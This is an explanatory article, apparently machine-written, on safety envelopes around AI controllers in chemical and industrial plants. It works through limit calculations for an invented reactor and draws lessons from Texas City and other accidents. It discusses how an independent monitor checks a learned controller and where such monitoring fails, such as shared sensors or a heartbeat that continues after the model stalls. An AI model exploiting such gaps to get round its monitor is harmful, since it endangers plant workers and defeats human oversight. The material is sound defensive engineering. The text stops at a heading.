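# Safety envelopes for AI-assisted control systems

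## What a safety envelope is and how it surrounds an AI controller

A safety envelope is a set of limits that people fix in advance and that a physical process must stay within, whatever its controller does. The process may be a chemical reactor, a cooling system or an aircraft in flight. The controller may be a person, a simple electronic device, or software that includes a model trained on data. Companies want to use trained models in controllers because some processes are hard to control with older automatic methods, and because a small gain in efficiency is worth a lot of money in a plant that rarely stops.

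Engineers find it hard to vouch for a trained model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) observes that such controllers are often too complex for any rigorous guarantee. It proposes leaving performance to the model and using a separate mechanism to enforce the limits. Engineers can verify that mechanism without understanding the model, and they need not verify it again after retraining the model. The tutorial cautions that the mechanism adds to confidence in a controller but cannot replace it.

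### The plant and its feedback loop

Control engineers call the thing under control the *plant*, whether it is a whole factory or a single pump. A *state variable* is a quantity that describes the plant's condition, such as temperature, pressure, level or speed. Sensors measure some of these variables. *Actuators* are the parts that act on the plant, such as valves, pumps, heaters and motors. In a *feedback loop*, the controller reads the sensors, works out a command, sends it to the actuators, then reads the sensors again and adjusts the command.

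In most industrial loops the controller also receives a *setpoint*, the target value it has to hold. A room thermostat set to 20 °C is a crude example. The standard controller in industry is the PID controller, which moves a valve according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

A distillation column in Japan illustrates the parts of a control system at industrial scale. ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, uses the column to purify butadiene. As late as 2022, conventional control loops could not run one part of it well. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the technology's supplier, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The column was the plant, the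 liquid level was a state variable, the valves were actuators, and the operator on shift was the controller.

An AI then took over the valves. It learned on a simulator that the engineers had built from plant data, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the best score. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, reports that the AI ran the column for 35 days without a break in early 2022 and then for most of a year, with about 40% less steam than manual control.

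### Three roles for the AI

An *AI-assisted controller* is a control system in which a learned model advises operators, writes setpoints or commands actuators. The model's role determines how many other checks a bad output must pass before it reaches the plant, and so how many bad outputs the envelope has to catch.

When the AI only advises, a person decides whether to apply its recommendations. ENEOS began this way, and for six months operators reviewed the recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The envelope must still guard against bad advice that a person accepts, and there is good reason to expect some. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government bodies, warns that operators who rely too heavily on an AI may miss safety information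 that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill of running the plant by hand. The limits therefore have to hold even when a person enters the settings.

When the AI writes setpoints, or target values, a conventional loop still moves the valve, using a formula that engineers understand well. But the formula doesn't account for whether a target is sensible, so the loop will hold a ruinous target as steadily as a good one. The envelope has to catch such targets. It also has to catch quick jumps between targets that are each acceptable on their own, because the plant may swing well past the new value before it settles.

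When the AI commands actuators directly, no conventional control loop sits between the model's output and the equipment. The envelope then has to handle a single wrong command, commands that oscillate, and a command that never arrives because the software has stalled. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before any operator notices it, and recommends limiting such control where no human is in the loop.

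An AI's role can also change from adviser to controller. In 2016, Google gave its data-centre operators an AI that recommended cooling settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the company let the AI act directly two years later, because operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. ENEOS deliberately moved in the same direction. Two cases prove little, but the incentive is clear. When an AI's advice is nearly always right, paying someone to enter it looks like an avoidable expense. A plant may design its envelope for an AI adviser and, a few years later, have the same limits around an AI that operates the valves directly.

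### What the envelope is not

Most plants already have numbers attached to their state variables, and few of those numbers belong to a safety envelope.

The *normal operating range* is where the plant runs well. *Operational Limits*, a white paper from the control-system maker Emerson, describes an efficient operating window whose edges can shift with market conditions or company goals. A plant that drifts outside this window wastes energy or wears out its equipment, perhaps for weeks, and may never set off an alarm. Movable edges suit a business target, but a safety limit must stay the same whatever the business conditions. The range within which Google let its AI optimise was also flexible. Gamble and Gao say that the company kept it narrow at first and meant to widen it as the technology matured.

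An *alarm* alerts a person and is useful because it gives them time to act. The *hard limit* is a further point at which protective action starts automatically and the AI cannot override it. Emerson calls the band between the alarm and this limit the "safety margin". The *damage point* is beyond the hard limit and is the value at which harm begins, which engineers know from design, testing or physics.

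American nuclear regulation has long distinguished between a similar pair of values. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, first issued in 1968, a "safety limit" protects the physical barriers that hold back radioactivity. The reactor's operator must choose a separate setting for the automatic protective device so that it corrects the situation before the plant exceeds the safety limit. The safety limit corresponds roughly to the damage point here, and the device setting to the hard limit. If a reactor does exceed a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the regulator agrees.

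People most often confuse the envelope with a constraint inside the AI's own objective. A designer can subtract points from the model's score whenever the temperature runs high, or have the software discard any action that it predicts will break a rule. Both are good practice. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology whom Yokogawa quotes, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning, and credits process knowledge built into that function for the reliability of the result. But a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can outweigh a penalty, and the software can let through an action that breaks a rule if its prediction is wrong.

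Google's data-centre cooling system applied safety constraints both inside the AI controller and outside it. Every five minutes, the AI took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and selected those that would save the most energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checked the AI's instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Only this local check is part of the safety envelope. If the neural networks had learned an inaccurate model of the cooling equipment, the constraints that relied on their predictions would have failed too, but the local check would still have worked, provided it used its own measurements and limits.

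ENEOS kept the same separation. Rule-based limits bounded the AI's output, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block an unsafe action or force a safe one) stayed in service. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told the supplier's users' conference in 2026. The system had by then run for more than four years. Neither company's account gives the number of times those limits had to act. Four smooth years are decent evidence that the model is reliable, though the source is a vendor's success story. They are very little evidence of whether the limits would work when needed.

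### Four kinds of content

A safety envelope lists the *monitored variables* and sets three kinds of limits. *Hard limits* are upper and lower bounds on those variables. *Rate limits* bound how fast a state variable or a command may change. *Time limits* bound how long the plant or the controller may stay in a given state before protective action begins. A component called the monitor compares measurements and commands with these limits, and a simpler backup controller takes over when the monitor removes the AI.

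The upper and lower limits have a compact mathematical form. Hobbs and colleagues write *x* for the full list of state variables and express each limit as a function that must never go negative:

φᵢ(x) ≥ 0, for i = 1, …, M

where M is the number of limits. For a maximum temperature, φ is simply the limit minus the temperature. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. The states that satisfy every inequality at once form what the tutorial calls the constraint set.

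The constraint set can include states from which a violation is unavoidable, so satisfying the constraints does not make a state safe. The tutorial's example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not touched the wall, so it satisfies the constraint, but braking cannot prevent a crash. Every plant has this problem because its actuators have finite strength. Valves take time to close, and the temperature of cooling water limits how fast it can remove heat.

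Bounds alone are not enough, so a safety envelope also includes rate limits and time limits. A rate limit covers a plant that is still within its bounds but approaching them too fast to stop in time. A time limit covers conditions that are harmless for a minute but cause considerable harm over an hour. It also covers a controller that has stopped sending commands while the plant keeps following the last one.

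### Where the idea comes from

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. Engineers plot an aircraft's airspeed against its load factor, the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, and draw a boundary around the combinations that the structure must withstand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964) requires a large aeroplane to be strong enough at every combination on or inside that boundary, and its operating limitations follow from the same diagram. A vertical gust can load the wings as heavily as a manoeuvre or more so, according to Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter. An envelope for a plant must also allow for disturbances, since the weather, the raw material or a failing pump can push a state variable towards its limit even when the controller does nothing wrong.

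For decades pilots had to know the envelope and stay within it themselves. Computers placed between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces then made it possible to enforce the envelope automatically. Airbus (2023) dates this change on its airliners largely to the A320 of 1988, whose electronic flight controls allowed the company to extend automatic protection to all the critical operational limits. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes such protection as a way to keep the pilot from exceeding the limits by accident or on purpose.

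Pilots objected to being unable to exceed the limit on purpose. Boeing chose soft limits. Near a threshold the crew gets warnings and the controls grow heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past 2.5 g. Aviation Today (1999) reports that Ron Rogers, an A320 captain at the Air Line Pilots Association, defended this freedom by arguing that overstressing an airframe may damage it, but less than flying into a hillside would. This is a good argument against a limit that binds everybody, because designers cannot foresee every emergency and a pilot may see something that no sensor measures. It has less force where the limit binds an AI and leaves a trained person some authority over the plant. The plant's owners decide separately how much authority that person should have.

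Process plants adopted written limits after explosions and toxic releases. A rule from OSHA (1992), the US workplace-safety regulator, took effect on 26 May 1992 and covers sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Under the current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, employers must record safe upper and lower limits for "such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". This list is open-ended, though it doesn't name rates of change or durations. Employers must also evaluate the consequences of going outside the limits, and their operating procedures must give steps for correcting or avoiding deviations. The Canadian Standards Association's *Requirements for the safe operating envelope of nuclear power plants* (2019) is the second edition of a standard first published in 2010, so the aviation term "envelope"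 had reached industrial standards by then.

### An illustrative reactor

This example uses an invented reactor with illustrative numbers. A tank holds a liquid mixture. Feed flows in, reacts and gives off heat, and a cooling jacket around the tank carries the heat away. An AI controls the feed valve and can set any flow up to 10 kg/min. In the safe state, where the reactor can remain without harm, the feed valve is closed and the cooling is fully on.

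The tank normally runs at 80 °C. At 120 °C its contents begin to decompose, releasing heat that speeds up the decomposition. Chemists call this a runaway. The damage point for temperature is therefore 120 °C.

Cold causes a less obvious problem, because feed that doesn't react can release its heat later if the tank warms up. Between 60 and 70 °C the reaction is slow, and 4 of every 10 kg of feed stay in the tank unreacted. Below 60 °C the reaction almost stops.

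| Illustrative reactor | Value |
|---|---|
| Feed, set by the AI | at most 10 kg/min |
| Normal temperature | 80 °C |
| Start of runaway decomposition (damage point) | 120 °C |
| Heating of the full contents per kg of feed, if it reacts uncooled | 0.2 °C |
| Feed left unreacted between 60 and 70 °C | 4 of every 10 kg |
| Reaction below 60 °C | practically stops |
| Accuracy of the thermometer | within 2 °C |
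| Response time | 1 minute |

The *response time* is the time from crossing a limit until the protective action takes full effect. In this reactor, closing the feed valve and turning the cooling water to full flow take full effect one minute after the limit is crossed. The thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, so at a reading of 80 °C the true temperature can be anywhere from 78 to 82 °C.

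## Choosing which variables to monitor

The example reactor has two dangers, overheating and a buildup of unreacted feed, but its thermometer shows only the first. Feed builds up when the tank runs cold, and the low temperature reading looks harmless. An engineer who started with the instruments already on the tank would probably set limits only on temperature.

A better procedure begins with the harms. The engineer lists them, traces each one back to the physical condition that comes before it, and only then looks for a measurement that reveals the condition early enough to act. "Early enough" is a matter of arithmetic:

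time from the first sign to the damage > sensor delay + response time

If the thermometer takes 30 seconds to register a change and the reactor takes one minute to respond, a useful measurement has to show trouble more than 90 seconds before the damage. A pressure gauge that moves only once the contents have started to decompose gives its warning too late, however accurate it is.

Overheating, a buildup of unreacted feed, or a loss of cooling can cause a runaway in this reactor, so the first list of variables is temperature, the amount of unreacted feed, and the flow of cooling water. If cooling fails, the water flow drops before the tank warms, so monitoring it as well as the temperature leaves more time to respond.

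### How engineers find the harms

A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, starts from the design. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) builds the method on guide words, and the 2001 edition gives "No", "More", "Less" and "Reverse" as examples. A team applies each word to each quantity in the design, then asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. In the reactor, "no cooling water" and "more feed" lead directly to overheating. "Less temperature" is especially useful to consider because it can mean that unreacted feed is accumulating, a hazard the team might otherwise dismiss as a nuisance.

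*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from the losses people want to prevent and concentrates on control. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: "the contents reach 120 °C" becomes "the contents must stay below 120 °C". Analysts then draw the loops of commands and feedback and examine each command. A controller can go wrong with a command in four ways:

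- It doesn't give the command when the plant needs it.
- It gives the command when doing so causes harm.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It holds the command too long or stops it too soon.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, looks for the causes by completing sentences such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …". The answers trace back to wrong feedback and failed sensors.

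HAZOP mostly identifies quantities in pipes and vessels. STPA adds the commands, their timing and the quality of the feedback they are based on. These matter more when a learned model gives the commands, since the software can run exactly as its developers built it and still open the feed valve at the wrong time. But an envelope shouldn't cover every hazard that STPA identifies. Thomas's worked example of a chemical reactor lists both the release of a toxic chemical and the inability to make the product. The second is a business problem, so it needs no hard limit.

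Both methods depend on who takes part. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* advises teams to record their assumptions and to include someone who knows both how crews do the work in practice and what the procedures require.

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, doubts that any team can list every unsafe command at the design stage, because AI components change their behaviour and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is probably right, but the argument is weaker for a list of physical harms. Retraining the model doesn't change the fact that the contents of the illustrative reactor decompose at 120 °C. It is therefore sensible to put the first hard limits on physical conditions and to assume that any list of unsafe commands is incomplete.

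### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while nothing flowed out. The tower overflowed, relief valves sent the liquid to a stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the accident. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives the level on the operators' screens and the level that the investigators calculated afterwards:

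| Time | Indicated level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The explosion came at 1:20 p.m. The indicated level had been falling all morning while the tower filled.

The instrument covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body, so once liquid covered the body completely, adding more made no difference. For the instrument's last hours, its reading depended only on the liquid's density. As the furnace heated the liquid, its density fell, and so did the indicated level. The instrument was calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water, but the hot liquid was only about 0.55 times as dense. The calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.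 The CSB calculated that a fully flooded instrument would show 78% of its range at the hot liquid's density, which is what the screen showed at 1:04.

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at about 8 feet, but its internal parts had worn and were binding. The glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. The tower had no automatic shutoff for the feed.

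BP already had what it called an operating envelope for this unit, but it contained no upper limit on the tower's level. The failure therefore began with the choice of variables, before any instrument gave a false reading. The only safe limit BP had documented for the tower was a pressure of 70 pounds per square inch, which was out of date because BP had lowered the permitted pressure to 40 in 2003. A different tower in the same unit had already overfilled in 1994, also with a misleading level reading.

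### Direct measurements, proxies and estimates

A *direct measurement* senses the dangerous quantity itself, and a *proxy* senses something that normally moves with it. Direct measurement is usually safer because a proxy and the dangerous quantity can stop moving together. But even a direct measurement can be wrong, as the tower's level instrument was accurate only for certain liquid densities and for levels within a 5-foot range. Engineers should therefore write the conditions for a valid reading next to each variable. When those conditions don't hold, the monitor should treat the quantity as unknown and possibly dangerous.

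A change in a proxy often has more than one possible cause. At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower reached 33 pounds per square inch because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. According to the CSB, the crew blamed overheating, which had raised the pressure in earlier startups, and opened a vent. A hard limit can work without a correct diagnosis if its protective action suits every likely cause. Shutting off both the feed and the heat would have been sensible in either case.

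Sometimes no instrument can measure the dangerous quantity at all. The illustrative reactor has no probe for unreacted feed, so its monitor uses a *mass balance*, which tracks what has gone in and subtracts what has reacted or left. For each minute in which the tank is cool:

unreacted feed now = unreacted feed a minute ago + (unreacted share × feed added)

The unreacted share is 1 below 60 °C, 0.4 between 60 and 70 °C, and practically zero at normal temperature. Feeding the full 10 kg/min for ten minutes at 65 °C leaves 40 kg unreacted, enough to heat the contents by 8 °C if it all reacts later without cooling. The same feed at 59 °C leaves 100 kg unreacted, enough to heat the contents by 20 °C.

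Because the thermometer can be off by 2 °C, a reading of 61 °C could mean a true temperature of 59 °C, and the monitor could record 40 kg of unreacted feed when the tank holds 100 kg. To be safe, the monitor should count all the feed as unreacted whenever the reading is below 62 °C, and at least 40% of it whenever the reading is below 72 °C. This will overestimate the unreacted feed, which reduces production somewhat but does not make the process less safe.

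The monitor should use a conservative figure for how much feed has reacted when it subtracts that amount from its estimate of unreacted feed. If the cooling water has warmed less than the reaction should have heated it, the feed is probably still in the tank, unreacted. Small errors in the flow meter also add up over the hours, which is one reason to back the estimate with a time limit on unreacted feed.

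An estimate like this can support a hard limit because engineers can check the formula by hand and take its inputs from instruments that the AI doesn't control. A neural network might estimate the same quantity more accurately most of the time, but the monitor would then depend on the kind of component that engineers find hard to vouch for.

Even a crude material balance can reveal a problem when one of its readings is wrong. At 10:10 a.m. in Texas City, the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, and the CSB concluded that there was probably no outflow. Subtracting one reading from the other would still have shown 15,900 barrels a day, or more than 660 an hour, accumulating in the unit. The control system didn't calculate the difference, and it displayed the two flows on separate screens. British investigators had recommended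 material-balance displays after a similar accident at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994.

### How many sensors, and which ones the AI may share

With several sensors on one variable, the designer must decide how many have to agree before protective action starts. Engineers call this *voting*. Suppose each thermometer on the illustrative reactor has 1 chance in 100 of missing a dangerous temperature when it occurs. Suppose also that on any given day each has 1 chance in 1,000 of reading falsely high. If the thermometers fail independently, the choices look like this:

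| Action starts when a high reading comes from | Chance of missing real danger | Chance of a false trip on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Both of two | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of three | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 330,000 |

A *false trip* is an unnecessary protective action. Two-of-three voting provides somewhat less protection than either-of-two voting, but it almost eliminates false trips.

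The calculation no longer holds if one cause can disable all the sensors together. If such a cause, perhaps a wrong calibration sheet, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the two-of-three arrangement misses about 1 danger in 770. A fourth identical thermometer would hardly help. At Texas City, leaking isolation valves had prevented workers from repairing the level transmitter and the high-level alarm, and probably from cleaning the sight glass.

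A sensor that works on a different principle offers more protection. For a tower, the CSB suggests instruments such as a pressure transmitter at the bottom, which responds to the weight of the liquid above. People still have to maintain these instruments. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled after a newly installed level transmitter failed, and the pressure indicators that could have revealed the error weren't working either.

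The monitor also needs a different sensor from the one the AI uses for control. Suppose the reactor's only thermometer drifts until it reads 10 °C low. An AI that holds the reading at 80 °C will warm the tank to 90 °C, and a monitor using the same thermometer will detect no problem. A flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX similarly relied on a single sensor. Separate wiring, power and calibration also matter, because a shared fault in any of them makes the second sensor useless as a check.

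The AI may also read the monitor's thermometer, provided that it cannot alter the reading. This allows an easy check of the two instruments against each other. Two working thermometers in the same liquid can differ by at most 4 °C, so a larger gap means that at least one is faulty, though it doesn't show which.

### Signals from the AI itself

Plant variables show changes that have already begun. Signals from the AI can reveal a problem before the plant responds, but the monitor should rely on some of them more than others. A hard limit requires a quantity that the monitor can determine without trusting the model, and a value beyond which automatic action is justified.

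| Signal | Problem it can reveal | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A dangerous instruction to the plant | Hard limit |
| Age of inputs | Decisions based on old readings | Hard limit |
| Validity of inputs | A broken or implausible sensor | Hard limit for a definite fault, warning for a suspicious one |
| Heartbeat | Software that has stopped | Hard limit |
| Distance from training conditions | A situation unfamiliar to the model | Warning |

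The monitor can read commands exactly. A command to open the feed valve when no cooling water is flowing is wrong whatever calculation produced it. The monitor should also check the effect of each command, since a valve can stick after the AI sends the command to close it.

The *age* of an input is equally definite if each reading includes the time it was taken. Leveson and Thomas count missing and delayed feedback among the causes of unsafe commands. *Validity* is harder to judge. A reading of 900 °C from this tank is plainly a fault, but a temperature that hasn't changed by even a tenth of a degree in an hour could mean a stuck sensor or a very steady tank, so it merits a warning and a technician's visit.

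A *heartbeat* is a signal that the AI software sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the signal stops, the monitor can act whatever the cause. However, a small routine can keep sending the signal after the model has stalled. Developers can reduce this risk by having the software send each beat only after it has computed a new command from fresh inputs.

*Distance from training conditions* measures how unusual the present situation is compared with the data on which the model learned. For a single variable, the simplest version is:

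distance = |current value − training average| ÷ standard deviation in training

The standard deviation measures how widely the training values were spread. If the reactor's training data averaged 80 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, then 65 °C is 7.5 standard deviations away. The training data contains almost nothing like it, so people should be wary of the model's commands at that temperature. But this distance doesn't show how close the reactor is to damage. A cold startup is far from the training data even when it goes perfectly, and a runaway can begin under conditions that are common in that data.

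Harel would go further with this kind of signal and have a system move to a safe mode whenever it cannot confidently match the situation to a known scenario. This is attractive where the safe state causes little disruption, but in the reactor it would mean closing the feed valve on many unusual but harmless days. Engineers can get much of the benefit with a plain limit instead. If they have trained and tested the AI only between 70 and 90 °C, the envelope can forbid it to run the plant outside that range. That limit depends on a thermometer rather than on a statistical score being right. A hard limit should not use the model's own confidence estimate, because it comes from the component that the monitor is there to check.

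### The cost of another variable

Each variable with a hard limit adds false trips, which is a reason not to monitor everything a plant can measure. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 per day, ten independent variables with one sensor each would cause between three and four false shutdowns a year, and fifty would cause about eighteen.

Every shutdown leads to a restart, which brings both expense and danger. Emerson counts the downtime and restart among the costs of reaching a safe state. A guideline that BP inherited from the Texas City refinery's previous owner describes startups and shutdowns as much more likely to go wrong than normal operation, and the explosion there happened during a startup.

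Still, the restart risk from monitoring one more variable is smaller than it first appears. At the same rate, an extra variable causes a false trip roughly every three years. If 1 restart in 10,000 ended in disaster, an invented but not absurd figure, those trips would lead to a disaster about once in 27,000 years. Monitoring a variable that guards against a real route to a runaway should prevent disasters more often than that. Restart risk is therefore a weak reason to leave a known hazard unmonitored, though it is a good reason to use voting and better sensors.

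People's reactions to nuisance trips and alarms are probably the larger problem. A crew tired of false trips can bypass the device that causes them, leaving it unable to provide any protection. Emerson recommends tracking bypasses, which often point to failing instruments or faulty logic, and treats repeated floods of alarms as a possible sign of overloaded operators. This is a vendor's advice, without published figures, but the evidence from Texas City fits it. By BP's own assessment, running the operator's three units in steady conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and on the day of the explosion he also had a startup to manage. One high-level alarm had come on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on throughout. Crews routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered this alarm during startups, so it gave them no useful warning.

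More alarms of that kind would have made no difference, but one independent, working measurement of the level that triggered an automatic shutdown might well have prevented the explosion. The accident is therefore evidence for adding a variable where a hazard has no reliable measurement, and against adding alarms that crews expect to ignore.

Assessing each variable separately is more useful than capping the number monitored. A variable should have a hard limit if engineers can name the harm, the condition that precedes it and an automatic action that will help. It should have a warning if an operator can act on it and has time to do so. Otherwise, the plant can record it for later study without interrupting anyone. No source here establishes a number of variables beyond which safety declines. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping system-level hazards once the list exceeds about seven to ten,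 but their reason is that reviewers struggle to spot what is missing from a long list, and one hazard may need several sensors.

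## Setting the upper and lower hard limits

Once engineers have chosen a variable, they need to set the value at which protective action starts. The example reactor's contents begin to decompose at 120 °C, so the hard limit must be lower. The thermometer may read low, feed keeps arriving while the valve closes, and any unreacted feed in the tank can still release heat after the valve closes. Engineers therefore start at the damage point and move the limit toward the normal operating range, with an allowance for each of these effects.

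### The upper limit

For a limit on the high side, the calculation is:

upper hard limit = damage point − measurement error − change during the response time − change still to come

| Illustrative reactor | Allowance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damage point | | 120 °C |
| Thermometer reads low | 2 °C | 118 °C |
| Feed arriving during the one-minute response (10 kg × 0.2 °C) | 2 °C | 116 °C |
| Unreacted feed already in the tank (50 kg × 0.2 °C) | 10 °C | 106 °C |

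The engineer rounds this down and sets the limit at 105 °C. The last allowance holds only if the tank never contains more than 50 kg of unreacted feed, which a separate time limit has to ensure.

Calculating forwards from a thermometer reading of 105 °C is a useful check. The true temperature may be 107 °C. Feed that arrives before the valve closes can raise it to 109 °C, and the unreacted feed can then raise it to 119 °C, 1 °C below the damage point.

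The calculation leaves out cooling because a failed water supply is one of the more likely reasons for the tank to be hot. The protective action includes full cooling, so the real peak should be lower if the water supply works. The speed of the reaction doesn't affect the result, because 0.2 °C per kilogram is the total heating however quickly it happens. That figure assumes a full tank, and a part-full one would need a lower limit.

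By contrast, the calculation assumes that the feed valve works as intended. If wear increased its response time from one minute to two, another 10 kg of feed would enter and the calculated limit would fall to 104 °C, so a limit of 105 °C would no longer be safe. Nobody looking at the temperature readings would notice the slower response. Engineers should therefore record the assumed response time next to the limit and remeasure it periodically.

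The damage point also needs to be cautious. The example treats 120 °C as the lowest temperature at which decomposition can begin. If laboratory tests had instead put the start of decomposition at 120 ± 5 °C, the calculation would have to begin at 115 °C and would give 101 °C.

### The lower limit, and why cold is dangerous

At 80 °C the feed reacts almost as soon as it arrives, and the jacket removes the heat as the reaction releases it. If something goes wrong, closing the feed valve removes the source of heat within a minute. Below 60 °C the feed builds up unreacted. Half an hour at full flow would leave 300 kg in the tank, enough to heat the contents by 60 °C when it reacts. If the tank then warmed up and the cooling failed, that heat alone could take it from 60 °C to the damage point. Closing the valve would not prevent this, because the unreacted feed would already be inside.

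An AI's training may do nothing to discourage this. If the designers subtract points only when the temperature runs high, the model receives no safety penalty when the tank is cold.

The lower limit has to stop the feed before much of it can collect. Suppose the tank can cool by at most 1 °C per minute. The allowances now go upwards:

60 °C + 2 °C (thermometer reads high) + 1 °C (cooling during the response) = 63 °C

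The engineer sets the lower limit at 65 °C. The calculation treats 60 °C as the damage point because almost none of the feed reacts below it, although nothing breaks at that temperature. The limit includes no allowance for further cooling after the feed valve closes, because no more unreacted feed enters the tank. Some unreacted feed still builds up between 65 and 70 °C, so the limit slows the buildup but doesn't prevent it.

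The wording of the protective action matters because every startup begins with a cold tank. OSHA advises that operating instructions distinguish startup from normal running and allow for the time a unit takes to heat up. If an engineer wrote "shut the reactor down below 65 °C", the crew would have to disable the limit for each startup. A limit worded "keep the feed valve closed below 65 °C" can stay active during both startup and normal running.

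At a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, Bayer CropScience used a vessel to decompose waste containing the pesticide methomyl in solvent. A similar protection, an interlock, blocked the waste until workers had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it to a minimum safe temperature. On 28 August 2008, during a restart, the reaction ran away and the vessel burst. EHS Today's *CSB*, a trade-magazine summary of the official findings, lists the deliberate overriding of that interlock as a principal cause. It also reports that the solution contained as much as 20% methomyl, in a vessel designed for less than 1%, and that about 2,500 gallons escaped. CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) records two deaths and eight injuries.

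### Alarms and the operating range

The alarms and the normal operating range go inside the hard limits. An alarm needs to leave an operator enough time to act, so its position depends on how fast the variable can move:

distance from alarm to hard limit = fastest credible change × time the operator needs

Suppose an operator of the illustrative reactor needs five minutes to notice an alarm, work out the cause and respond. Fresh feed at full flow with no cooling heats the tank by 2 °C per minute, so the high alarm goes 10 °C below the upper hard limit. The tank cools by at most 1 °C per minute, so the low alarm goes 5 °C above the lower hard limit.

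| Illustrative reactor | Low side | High side |
|---|---|---|
| Damage point | 60 °C | 120 °C |
| Hard limit | 65 °C | 105 °C |
| Alarm | 70 °C | 95 °C |
| Normal operating range | from 75 °C | to 85 °C |

A sudden reaction of stored feed could heat the tank faster than 2 °C per minute and leave the operator less than five minutes to respond. This is tolerable for an alarm, because the hard limit doesn't rely on the operator.

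Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article by two process-safety consultants, describes a similar arrangement in industry. Operating limits mark the edges of the normal zone, which in the article's example runs from 100 to 120 °C. Between the operating limits and the safe limits, operators or the control system try to bring the process back to the normal zone. Some plants have a further buffer between the safe limits and the point where the worst consequences become possible, but many don't, and in those plants harm can begin at the safe limit itself.

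### Confusing one kind of limit with another

OSHA's process safety rule requires safe upper and lower limits in the technical information about the process, and operating limits in the written procedures. It doesn't prescribe how to calculate either set of limits or require an automatic device to act at a specified margin before a safe limit.

Plants covered by the rule must audit their compliance every three years. According to Chemical Processing, sites that existed in 1992 had been through seven to nine audits by the time of the article, and auditors were still finding the two sets of limits mixed up. Some plants had a single list of "limits" and couldn't say which kind they were. Others presented the control system's alarm settings as their limits, though many of those settings exist to protect product quality. The article is based on its authors' experience and doesn't count how often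 each fault occurs, so it is better evidence that the confusion persists than of how common it is.

The mistake can go in either direction, as the illustrative reactor shows. If someone entered the 120 °C damage point into the monitor as the hard limit, the true temperature could reach 134 °C once the three allowances were used up. If someone mistook the 105 °C hard limit for the damage point and subtracted the allowances again, the limit would be 91 °C, which is below the high alarm and only 6 °C above the normal range.

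Inconsistent terminology makes the limits easier to confuse. Many companies write of "safe operating limits", which could mean either of OSHA's sets. eCFR's *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, part of a newer American framework for licensing nuclear plants, uses "operating limits" for values beyond which a required safety function could fail. In a chemical plant, those would correspond more closely to the safe limits. A supplier configuring an AI's monitor from a customer's documents should therefore ask what each number means before using it.

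The written consequence of exceeding a limit is a good test of whether the limit's owner understands it. Auditors find entries such as "lifting the PSV", which means only that a pressure relief valve will open. The entry should state the harm that would follow if the valve failed, such as a burst vessel and a toxic release. A mismatch between documents may also suggest that a limit is poorly understood. The consultants give the example of a safe limit of 100 pounds per square inch on equipment whose relief valve opens at 150. Someone has to find out whether there is a good reason for the difference.

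A useful record for each hard limit would therefore include the damage point, the harm expected there, every allowance, and the protective action. A later engineer can then see whether the limit already includes a margin.

### How the American nuclear rule separates the limits

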